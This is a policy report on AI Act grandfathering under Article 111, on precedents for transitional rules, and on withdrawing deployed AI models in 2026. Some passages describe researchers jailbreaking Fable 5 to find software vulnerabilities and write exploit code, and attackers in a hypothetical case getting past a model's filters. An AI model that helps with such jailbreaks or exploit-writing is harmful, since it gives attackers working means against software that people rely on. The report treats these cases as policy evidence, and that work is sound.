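The main example of grandfathering for AI is Article 111 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council amended in July 2026. Its most important exemption is for high-risk systems, which come in two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices and lifts.

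| System | On the market or in use before | What its provider or user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the EU's large shared databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| High-risk, Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk, Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk, intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
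| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark the output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

The databases in the first row include the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards across Europe use to look up wanted people and stolen goods. Until 2030, the EU only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it evaluates or changes these databases.

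The relief for general-purpose models probably matters less than it seems, because providers replace them quickly. GPT-4o, for example, left ChatGPT eighteen months before the 2027 deadline. The grace period for marking synthetic content was the shortest. The Commission had wanted to give providers until February 2027 (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025, *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies*), but the legislature cut the extra time from six months to four.

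Prohibited practices get no exemption. The new ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images, for example, took effect on 2 December 2026 for both old and new systems.

For high-risk systems, the exemption may be broader than its purpose requires. Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators of older systems "only if" the design changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts those systems from the Act's enforcement powers as well as its technical requirements. An authority that found an exempt hiring tool to be harmful might then be unable to order its repair or recall under Article 79, and would have to use another law, such as data protection or discrimination law.

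### A recruitment tool under Article 111

Suppose that in March 2027 a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants. Recruitment tools are on the Annex III list, so the cut-off is 2 December 2027.

If a retailer buys the tool that summer and never changes it, neither the retailer nor the company ever has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements for it, such as checking the training data for bias or making sure a person can overrule the result.

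A second retailer that signs up in 2031 gets the same exemption. According to the amending regulation's recitals, once a provider has lawfully put one unit on the market before the cut-off, later units of the same "type and model" are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. This makes sense for scanners coming off a production line, but for hosted software a new "unit" may be just a new customer account. The rule is also more generous than the Microsoft Word injunction, which spared only existing customers.

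In early 2028 the company sells the tool to a city government. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which gives the company and the city about two and a half years. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The 2030 date clearly applies if the company advertises to city halls. But if the company describes the tool in its brochure only as "for employers", it could argue that it never intended the tool for public authorities, and the city might end up with a permanently exempt system.

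In autumn 2028 the company rebuilds the tool around a new language model, and the tool now ranks applicants quite differently. If that is a significant change, the company must fully comply straight away, which includes putting the new version through a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the high-risk requirements. In that case, the city can no longer wait until 2030 if it takes the new version. The first retailer's position is less clear. If the company keeps the old version running for the retailer, the recital on types and models suggests that the old version stays exempt. But companies that host software usually move all their customers to the new version, which would end the exemption for everyone.

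### When an update ends the exemption

The exemption therefore depends heavily on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original EU AI Act treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

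Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, tries this definition on a hiring tool. A retailer starts using the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. That is probably a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider of the modified system, with all a provider's duties. Schnurr finds smaller changes harder to classify:

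- retraining the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which may shift its accuracy between demographic groups;
- lowering the score that an applicant needs to reach the shortlist; and
- replacing the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version.

The definition is hard to apply to older systems because it compares a change with the initial conformity assessment, and a tool that went on sale before the rules applied never needed one. A strict authority could say that the provider therefore foresaw no changes, so any update that bears on the requirements ends the exemption. The provider could reply that an update cannot affect the compliance of a system that never had to comply. The strict reading would end many exemptions within months, while the provider's reading could preserve them for decades.

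The texts also differ on purpose, since Recital 177 mentions changes in "design or intended purpose" but Article 111 mentions only design. A company might argue that it can keep the exemption if it starts selling an unaltered hiring tool for deciding whom to dismiss. The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, which will need to cover exempt systems as well as assessed ones.

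A system can also become less safe without any change to its design. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to another, which monitors whether patients get worse after the operation. If the first vendor recalibrates its scores, the second system may raise alarms too late, even though nobody has changed it. An exemption that ends only when a system's design changes would still cover the second system.

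### Why postponing the rules exempted more systems

The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules. The cut-off for the exemption is now the date those rules start to apply, so every system companies launch before then will also be exempt.

For Annex III systems, the rules' start date and the exemption cut-off both moved by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the start date moved by one year, from August 2027 to August 2028, but the cut-off moved by two years. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the old cut-off was 2 August 2026 for both groups. Under the original Act, the maker of an AI scan reader launched in January 2027 would have had to comply from that August, but now it may never have to.

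The EDPB and EDPS, the EU's privacy authorities, objected to the exemption in 2021, when the Act was still a draft. In January 2026 they warned that the later date would exempt more "legacy" systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls the provision "a loophole" in Soares (2026), *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. He thinks it gives companies the most reason to rush out their riskiest systems, because those carry the most obligations. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, makes a similar complaint. None of these critics names a company that has acted on this incentive.

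The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the amendment, justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were behind schedule, and that complying without them would cost more. The Commission estimated that its whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million, but it did no formal impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The original Act gives a different reason for the exemption itself, which is to avoid disrupting the market and let people keep using the systems they have.

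Missing standards are a good reason to delay compliance until the standards exist, but they do not explain why a tool launched in 2027 should still be exempt in 2035. Continuity of use is closer to an argument from dependence, but the exemption in Article 111 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not anybody depends on the system, so a hiring tool with two customers gets the same exemption as one with two thousand. The Act also exempts private employers indefinitely, although many of them could go back to reading applications. Public authorities must comply by 2030, even though a welfare office may have nobody left to do the work by hand.

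### Kaplow on expected relief

Louis Kaplow, an American law professor and economist, set out the standard economic argument behind the critics' worry about incentives in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). Investors lose money when tastes change or a rival invents something better, and governments seldom compensate them. Kaplow saw little reason to treat the risk of a new law differently. Investors who expect to bear the cost of a future rule will consider it when deciding what to build, but if they expect compensation, an exemption or a long delay, they will invest too much in whatever the rule is meant to restrict.

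Suppose a company can build a hiring tool quickly for €2 million or build one that meets the planned rules for €3 million. Making the quick version compliant later would cost another €4 million, and the company thinks there is an 80% chance that the rules will be adopted.

1. With no relief, the quick version has an expected cost of 2 + (0.8 × 4) = €5.2 million, so the company builds the better one.
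2. With a certain exemption, the quick version costs €2 million, so the company builds that. The applicants whom it wrongly rejects bear the difference.
3. If the company merely thinks an exemption is likely, with probability *q*, the quick version costs 2 + 3.2 × (1 − *q*). That is less than €3 million whenever *q* is above about 69%.

So a legislature that often grants relief can encourage risky products before it has promised anything.

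One argument for grandfathering is that people who obeyed the law when they invested deserve some protection, and that a sudden rule could ruin them. Kaplow answered that insurance and diversified investment spread such losses better than government relief does. That works for a shareholder with a diversified portfolio, but much less well for a founder with all her savings in one product. His argument also depends on the new rule being a good one. If the rule is a mistake, exempting people from it limits the damage.

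Neither point does much to justify the exemption in Article 111. The AI Act became law in August 2024, so a company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 has known for three years roughly what the EU will require, even if the detailed standards are missing.

A better argument for exempting old systems is that altering a finished product can cost more than designing it properly from the start. If the €4 million repair would prevent only €1 million of harm, leaving the old tool alone may be sensible. But a software company pays for most of a repair once and can then apply it to every customer's copy. The same repair prevents more harm as the company sells more copies, which weakens the case for an exemption. Article 111 nevertheless lets the company keep selling exempt copies without limit.

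### Old power plants that never closed

The U.S. Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power plants to meet federal emission limits but exempted existing plants until their owners modified them in a way that increased pollution. Congress expected the old plants to wear out and close.

Many coal plants that were exempted from new air pollution rules kept running for decades. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007), the law professors Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz explain how the exemption contributed to this. Only new plants needed expensive equipment to clean their exhaust. As the rules for new plants became stricter, owners saved more by repairing old plants instead of replacing them, so the rules helped keep some of the dirtiest plants open.

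Owners and regulators then spent years arguing about what counted as a modification. The Environmental Protection Agency exempted routine maintenance and repair, which gave owners a reason to describe large projects as routine. In the 1980s, a Wisconsin utility planned to replace major parts of a plant whose units dated from 1935 to 1950 so that it could run until 2010. The agency said this was not routine, and in 1990 a federal appeals court agreed. In 2003, the agency tried to set a clear threshold by treating equipment replacements as routine if they cost no more than 20% of a unit's replacement cost. The D.C. Circuit struck down that rule in 2006.

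The exemption could also discourage useful repairs, since a large improvement might end it, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found some signs that owners spent less on old plants when enforcement became stricter, but no clear effect on fuel efficiency or emissions.

AI providers also have to choose between updating a system and keeping its exemption, but their systems become outdated faster than power plants do. A power plant can sell electricity for sixty years with much the same boiler, while a hiring tool built on a 2027 language model may be obsolete by 2030. Competition will push many providers to update and give up the exemption. The systems that stay exempt longest will probably be those whose customers cannot easily switch, or chose them for their low price and care little about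 how well they work. A provider of such a system may also hold back a fix for biased rankings for fear that it would count as a significant change and end the exemption.

### Medical devices and the moving deadline

A fixed end date avoids this reason to leave a product unimproved, but only if people believe the date will hold. The EU's rules for medical devices show how hard it can be to make such a date believable. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, after scandals that included a French company filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Devices with certificates under the old rules could stay on sale for a transitional period. The EU has since changed the timetable four times, twice for devices in general and twice for diagnostic tests such as blood tests.

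| Year of change | Products | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Devices | New rules start in May 2021 instead of May 2020, because of the pandemic |
| 2022 | Diagnostic tests | Transition extended to between May 2025 and May 2027 |
| 2023 | Devices | Transition extended from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028 |
| 2024 | Diagnostic tests | Transition extended again, to between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029 |

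In 2023 the EU gave riskier devices, such as pacemakers, until the end of 2027 to be certified under the new rules, and most others until the end of 2028. When the Commission proposed this extension, it had figures from the private assessors that certify devices showing that 17,095 of the 22,793 certificates under the old rules would expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, and the assessors had issued 1,990 certificates. At that pace the assessors would have issued about 7,000 by May 2024.

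These figures are much better evidence of dependence than most claims in court cases, because outsiders could count the certificates and compare them with the assessors' pace. But a backlog of certificates does not show which patients would go without treatment, because one certificate can cover many products and some expiring products had substitutes. Doctors worried about specific devices, such as catheters for children with heart defects, which few companies make. The Commission could have limited the extension to devices like these, but it did not have time to work out which ones qualified.

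The backlog arose because there were too few assessors, which manufacturers could not control, and because many manufacturers had not yet applied. The same extension covered both the manufacturers waiting for an assessor and those that had not applied. Companies that had paid for early certification saw slower rivals get more time for free.

The 2023 extension improved on the earlier ones by adding conditions. A manufacturer generally had to apply for certification by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with an assessor by 26 September 2024. Its device could not pose an unacceptable risk or change significantly in design or purpose. A company that did nothing therefore lost its extra time in 2024, years before the final date.

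The ban on significant changes raised the power-plant problem again, but regulators explained how it applied to software. Schnurr recommends their guidance as a model for the AI Act because it includes examples of changes that are and aren't significant, and a flowchart for telling them apart. Broadly, a system keeps its exemption after a bug fix or security update but may lose it if its algorithm is replaced with a new one.

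Some AI products could benefit from both sets of transitional rules. For example, software that reads medical scans and has an old certificate might stay on sale until the end of 2028 under the medical device rules. If its maker then gets a new certificate without changing the design, the software could remain exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules after that.

### What each kind of exemption encourages

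| Exemption | Example | What an owner gains from |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Later sales of an unchanged private hiring tool | Launching before the cut-off and selling the old design for as long as possible |
| Until a fixed date | Public authorities' AI systems; medical devices | Preparing, if the date is credible; otherwise, waiting and asking for more time |
| Until modification | Old US power plants; high-risk AI systems | Avoiding improvements, or describing them as maintenance |

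Article 111 combines the first and third kinds for private users of high-risk AI. This combination is poor because it rewards companies for launching early and then for changing little. A fixed end date is better for almost every purpose in this report, because it gives users time to find a substitute and still ends the exemption. However, a legislature can postpone the date. If manufacturers expect a postponement, too few of them will be ready and the legislature will have to grant one. The 2023 conditions for medical devices partly address this problem, because they required companies to take steps that an outsider could check long before the exemption ended.

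The EU could apply the same approach to private high-risk systems. It could give them the 2030 deadline that public authorities already have, require providers to apply for any outside assessment they need well before then, and end sales to new customers once the standards are available. It could also let providers fix safety defects and bias without losing the exemption. Hospitals and employers that already use a system would keep it for several years, and providers would gain little from rushing unfinished systems onto the market.

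## Withdrawing a deployed model: two cases from 2026

Recalls, phase-outs and temporary exemptions work only if somebody can take the system out of use. For an AI model, that depends on where it runs and who holds a copy. In 2026 the US government twice made people stop using Anthropic's models, once within hours and once over several months. Neither order followed a finding that a model had broken the law, but the two cases are probably the best evidence so far of what withdrawing a model involves.

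### Who holds the copy

A model that the provider hosts is the easiest to withdraw, because customers have no copies to return or delete.

Many businesses instead reach a model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If the model is withdrawn, the cloud company may also have to cut off access and later restore it. When Anthropic brought back its model Fable 5 in July 2026, customers of the three cloud companies got access a little later than users of Anthropic's own platforms, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

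Some copies of Claude are on closed networks. Scientific American reports that Palantir hosts the model inside secure US military networks. Anthropic could stop supplying new versions to such a network, but somebody with access to it would probably have to remove the version already installed.

A company can also use a model unknowingly, as a component of a product it bought. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for withdrawn models in sales platforms, coding tools and customer-facing systems. It suggests checking model names, aliases (labels that can point to different models over time) and the rules that route requests between systems. The maker of such a product can replace the model, but instructions and tests written for the old one may not work with the new one.

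Finally, some providers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. A provider can withdraw such a model by taking down the download page, but it cannot recall the copies. Much the same is true of a hosted model whose weights leak. An authority can still order a known user, such as a hospital, to stop using its copy. In an appendix to a 2023 paper on withdrawing AI models, O'Brien, Ee and Williams note that most large deployments run in the data centres of cloud companies, which could cut off big users of a published model. Neither measure would stop someone who runs a small model at home.

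### From small limits to a full shutdown

That paper, by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was an early attempt to plan for withdrawal. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort a provider's options into five groups:

1. block particular users, or keep only those on an approved list;
2. cap the number of requests or users;
3. restrict what the model can do, for example by filtering its answers;
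4. forbid certain uses, such as those where a failure could kill someone;
5. shut the model down, by taking it off the market, cutting the power or destroying it.

A provider can combine these limits. In one of the paper's invented cases, criminals and political groups misuse a model to run swarms of software agents. The provider cuts hourly requests for everyone except customers such as emergency services and energy companies. Partial limits don't always work. In another case, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the provider can repair them. The provider considers keeping approved customers online but decides that the attackers could break into those accounts, so it shuts off everyone.

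The paper recommends that providers and customers agree on fallbacks beforehand. It also suggests that service contracts should expressly allow the provider to restrict a model, and that companies holding a copy of the weights should have to follow the developer's decision. Those steps work only for models whose provider still controls access. The paper leaves out openly published models because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

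O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to pull a model as more products came to depend on it. They compared two early withdrawals. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta removed Galactica, a model that made up false answers, after three days. Hardly anyone had built anything on either. Shutting down an older model could break customers' products and send those customers to a competitor. The researchers expected pressure against such a shutdown from customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators.

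This was a prediction, and the paper offered no data on models that people had used for longer. OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o after users protested, described earlier, partly fits the prediction, but OpenAI had removed that model to make way for a newer one, not because it was dangerous.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: off in one evening

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

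Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it, and it took effect immediately. Anthropic disabled both models late that day, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The company therefore had at most a few hours' notice, and its customers had practically none. Anthropic's other models, including the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

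A restriction on foreign nationals belongs in the first of the five groups above. Anthropic went straight to the fifth because it lacked the tool for the first. Even a provider that checks its own customers' passports would struggle to check those of people who use the model through someone else's product.

### What each side said

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards with cleverly worded requests. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

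Anthropic thought this was a very weak reason to withdraw a model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same tasks, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on writing the exploit could do it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic also argued that no provider can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the government's standard would stop nearly every new release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

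The company that ran these tests wanted its product back, but the government offered little to counter them. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said the order rested on an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model, and that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre does such assessments. He also said the bureau had not consulted the other departments that review export licences, because this kind of letter did not require it (S&P Global (2026)).

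The legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains that the department had previously said, in three published opinions, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive cancelled.

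Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent the department twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other available models had the same capability, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what the company would have to do to get the model back into service. When the Danish and Italian privacy regulators restricted Google's school products and ChatGPT, respectively, they published the conditions for lifting the restrictions. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted.

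### How the models came back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, many of which run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, and Fable 5 was back the next day, nineteen days after it went offline.

Fable 5 returned with its capabilities restricted by a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch the technique in Amazon's report, and reports that it blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and some users complained within days that the model had become worse.

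For future models, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access for testing, tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and work on a common security standard for the industry. It is hard to tell which of these promises were conditions of the models' return. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear what had changed to satisfy the department, particularly on access by foreign nationals, which had been the subject of the order.

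If the classifier was the real remedy, the government could have ordered Anthropic to add it by a deadline and limited the model's hacking-related answers in the meantime. The shutdown made the matter urgent for Anthropic, much as the Italian ban had for OpenAI. But it also stopped people using the model for everything else, from writing essays to analysing spreadsheets, because of a weakness in one area.

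Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but few of them could have come to depend on it in three days. Most customers had been using Opus 4.8 or a similar model the week before and could go back. The most likely exceptions were companies whose software switches to the newest model automatically, since they may have been using Fable 5 without having decided to. The suspension is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening, but it provides little evidence about what happens when people need the model.

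The government avoided even that much disruption with OpenAI. In the last week of June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small set of approved customers. The public did not have the models yet, so nobody had to give them up.

### Claude in the US defence department

The defence department's case began with a dispute over contract terms. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human control. When talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the measures of 27 February 2026 described earlier. No one had found Claude unsafe for the work it was doing, and the military went on using it. The case is useful mainly as evidence about moving work from one supplier to another.

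Claude had been part of military systems since 2024. The military used it to sort satellite images and drone footage, help identify possible targets and support research, according to 吳's *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (2026), a Taiwanese account of BBC reporting. Fortune (2026) reports that it was the only AI model cleared for classified work until about the time of the order. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, recalled that its leaders were startled when he pointed out how much they depended on one supplier. Eleven days before the order, a senior official told Axios that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

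Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to transfer its services to another provider. An internal memo then gave the military 180 days to remove the company's products and allowed exemptions. An exemption process can also help a regulator learn which work is hardest to move, if applicants have to show that they have no fallback.

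Contractors got no such period. Hegseth barred them from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and some reacted within days. An investor in defence start-ups said that ten of his companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). These companies may have depended on Claude less than the military did, or had more to lose by waiting.

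### How long would replacement take?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate to justify the six months. On 17 March, almost three weeks after the order, the department's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

The main difficulty was the software around the model. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and that the work came afterwards, in reworking everything built around the old one. Palantir's Maven system, which gives commanders intelligence analysis and helps them choose targets, contained many instructions and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone wrote that Palantir would have to replace the model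 and rebuild parts of Maven, but they could not find out how long that would take.

Many people who used Claude did not want to lose it. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), one official called the change wasteful but said staff were obeying because nobody wanted to end a career over it. Some had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Programmers were frustrated to lose Claude Code, which many of them used to write software, though another senior official thought they should not have relied on a single tool.

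Working in Excel is a kind of fallback, but these accounts do not include the measurements a court would need, such as how much of the work staff could still do or what errors they made. The accounts show that a phase-out can cause losses well before its final date. People who expect to lose a tool, and fear being the last to use it, may stop using it before the replacement is ready.

Some units moved quickly. A colonel told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*) that the Marine Corps had decided by 20 March not to use Claude in Maven.

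### When did the military stop?

The six months ran out at the end of August before the work was finished. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the move was about 90% complete, that all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that the transition had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He also called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake.

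Michael had helped drive the change and had an incentive to describe it as a success. He did not say what the 90% was a percentage of. If it was a percentage of systems, the remaining 10% could have included some of the most heavily used ones.

Another official at the same conference was less satisfied with the department's AI tools. With a private Claude subscription at home, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Much of that gap arose because the department's general-purpose AI platform did not allow uses such as building agents or connecting the AI to an inbox, so the difference is not evidence that the new models were worse.

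In October the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. 吳 reports that several sources told the BBC Claude had remained in use until early that month, including for operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems were not "plug and play" and that removing one after integration was painful.

By the sources' account, the last 10% would have taken about three more weeks from 10 September at the average pace since February. That would have meant finishing in the first days of October, only a few days after Michael's forecast of the end of September. The account is harder to reconcile with the claim that all the Palantir work had moved months before, though the remaining uses may have been in other intelligence systems. Either way, the department missed its own deadline by about a month, and the replacement took a little over seven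 months in total.

### Two courts, two rulings

The department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, as described earlier. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government could not use the contract dispute to make other agencies cut ties with the company or to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it.

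On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the other law, upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the department to label Anthropic a risk after the company refused to allow certain uses, and rejected the argument that the label was a punishment for its views. Anthropic said it was considering asking the full court to review the decision (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

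Neither ruling required the military to keep Claude, so the phase-out did not depend on who won. The lawsuits also took about as long as the move to other suppliers. By the time Lin ruled, most of the work had probably moved, and even a complete victory would not have brought it back.

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority, took seriously the possibility of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation because of their maker's restrictions. Hegseth had raised this danger, but it had not happened. A provider needs the same control over its model to carry out a recall. A customer that sees this control as a threat has a reason to demand a copy on its own network or use a model with published weights, and both are harder to withdraw.

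### What the two cases have in common

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude in the defence department |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | 3 days | More than a year |
| What users lost | Two models; the supplier's others stayed | Every model from one supplier |
| Substitutes | Older Claude models, immediately | Rival models, which had to be installed on classified networks |
| Integration | Slight for most users | Deep, especially in Maven |
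| Notice | A few hours at most | Six months |
| Time taken | One evening | Just over seven months |

The two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The defence department had used Claude for longer, but it also had to replace the supplier, work on closed networks and keep military operations going. A hospital that has used a hosted model for two years might need seven weeks to replace it, or might need longer than the department did if it must get the new model certified.

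The department's seven months could be too short or too long an estimate for other organisations. Its leaders wanted Claude gone, and staff feared for their careers if they resisted. A hospital facing a recall would usually want to keep its system and might work more slowly. But the department also had to install a new model on a secret network during a war, which few hospitals have to do.

The cases also do not really test O'Brien and colleagues' warning that integration would make companies reluctant to pull a model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because the government ordered it to, and if it did refuse to act voluntarily, the three-day-old model had too few dependent users to explain the refusal. In the military's case, the provider had no decision to make. The warning would be tested if a provider discovered a serious defect in a model that thousands of businesses had used for a year and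 had to choose between shutting it down within hours and leaving it on.

In both cases, the main fallback was another advanced AI model. Fable 5's users could go back to Opus 4.8, and the military moved to ChatGPT and Grok. A fallback like this would not help if it had the same defect. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities that had led the government to act against Fable 5. If the government had treated every model with that ability the same way, it would have removed most of the substitutes that made the June shutdown easy to bear.

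## Preparing in advance to be able to stop

The US defence department took months to replace Claude partly because it had no substitute ready on its classified networks. An organisation can prepare a fallback long before anyone orders it to stop using an AI system, but few AI laws require this. The most developed rules on fallbacks apply to banks and other financial firms.

### Living wills for banks

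In the crisis of 2008, US authorities had to choose between rescuing large financial companies with public money and letting them collapse, as Lehman Brothers did. Congress tried to create a better option in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, a report by Congress's audit office, explains that certain financial companies must file *resolution plans*, often called living wills, which describe how they could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way. In outline:

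1. The bank identifies the services that the economy could not easily do without, such as processing payments, and lists the staff, software and contracts behind each.
2. It explains how those services would carry on while it sells or closes the rest of the business.
3. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, review the plan. If they jointly find that it is not credible, the bank must correct and resubmit it.
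4. If the bank still does not fix the plan, the agencies can make it hold more capital or can restrict its growth, activities or operations, under the rule that appears in the eCFR's *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan*.

In 2016 the agencies found five large banks' plans not credible and gave them until 1 October to fix the problems, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve Board and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly determine*. Four did, but Wells Fargo did not, and in December the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the ban four months later, after the bank had improved its plan.

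Regulators found less to criticise in later reviews. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) reports weaknesses in the plans of four of the eight largest banks. The FDIC thought Citigroup's plan was not credible, but the Federal Reserve thought its weakness was less serious. When the two agencies disagree, the milder finding applies. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports that by the next round the banks had fixed their weaknesses in handling derivatives, and that the agencies found no shortcomings in the plans of the eight banks or of 56 foreign ones.

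The banks have clearly become better at writing plans. It is less certain that the plans would work, because none of the eight has failed since. Credit Suisse had a resolution plan too, but when it got into trouble in March 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy it instead of carrying out the plan. The FDIC closed several smaller US banks that spring and ran some of them temporarily. Its head, Travis Hill, considers running failed banks costly and usually undesirable, and thinks it is generally best to sell them over a weekend, according to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill highlights lessons from large bank failures and resolution planning reforms* (2025). Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, calls the planning process "seriously flawed" and doubts that it adds much value (ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026)).

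The FDIC's Hill wants to ask large banks for fewer hypothetical strategies and to charge them less for deposit insurance if they show they are prepared for failure. They could do this by quickly filling a "virtual data room", an online store of the records a buyer would need (Independent Banker's *FDIC’s Hill previews proposed updates to resolution planning, assessments* (2026)). A hospital could similarly show that it can give another AI supplier, within a day, the data, instructions and test cases needed to take over. A regulator would learn more from this than from a fifty-page plan.

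Stopping a bank's growth is also a penalty worth copying, because regulators can threaten it without interrupting the services customers already use. A health regulator could likewise forbid a hospital to extend an AI tool to new departments until it has a fallback for the departments that already use it.

### Exit plans for technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, addresses a problem closer to dependence on AI. Article 28 requires a firm that relies on an outside technology service for a critical or important function to be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaking financial rules or harming its clients.

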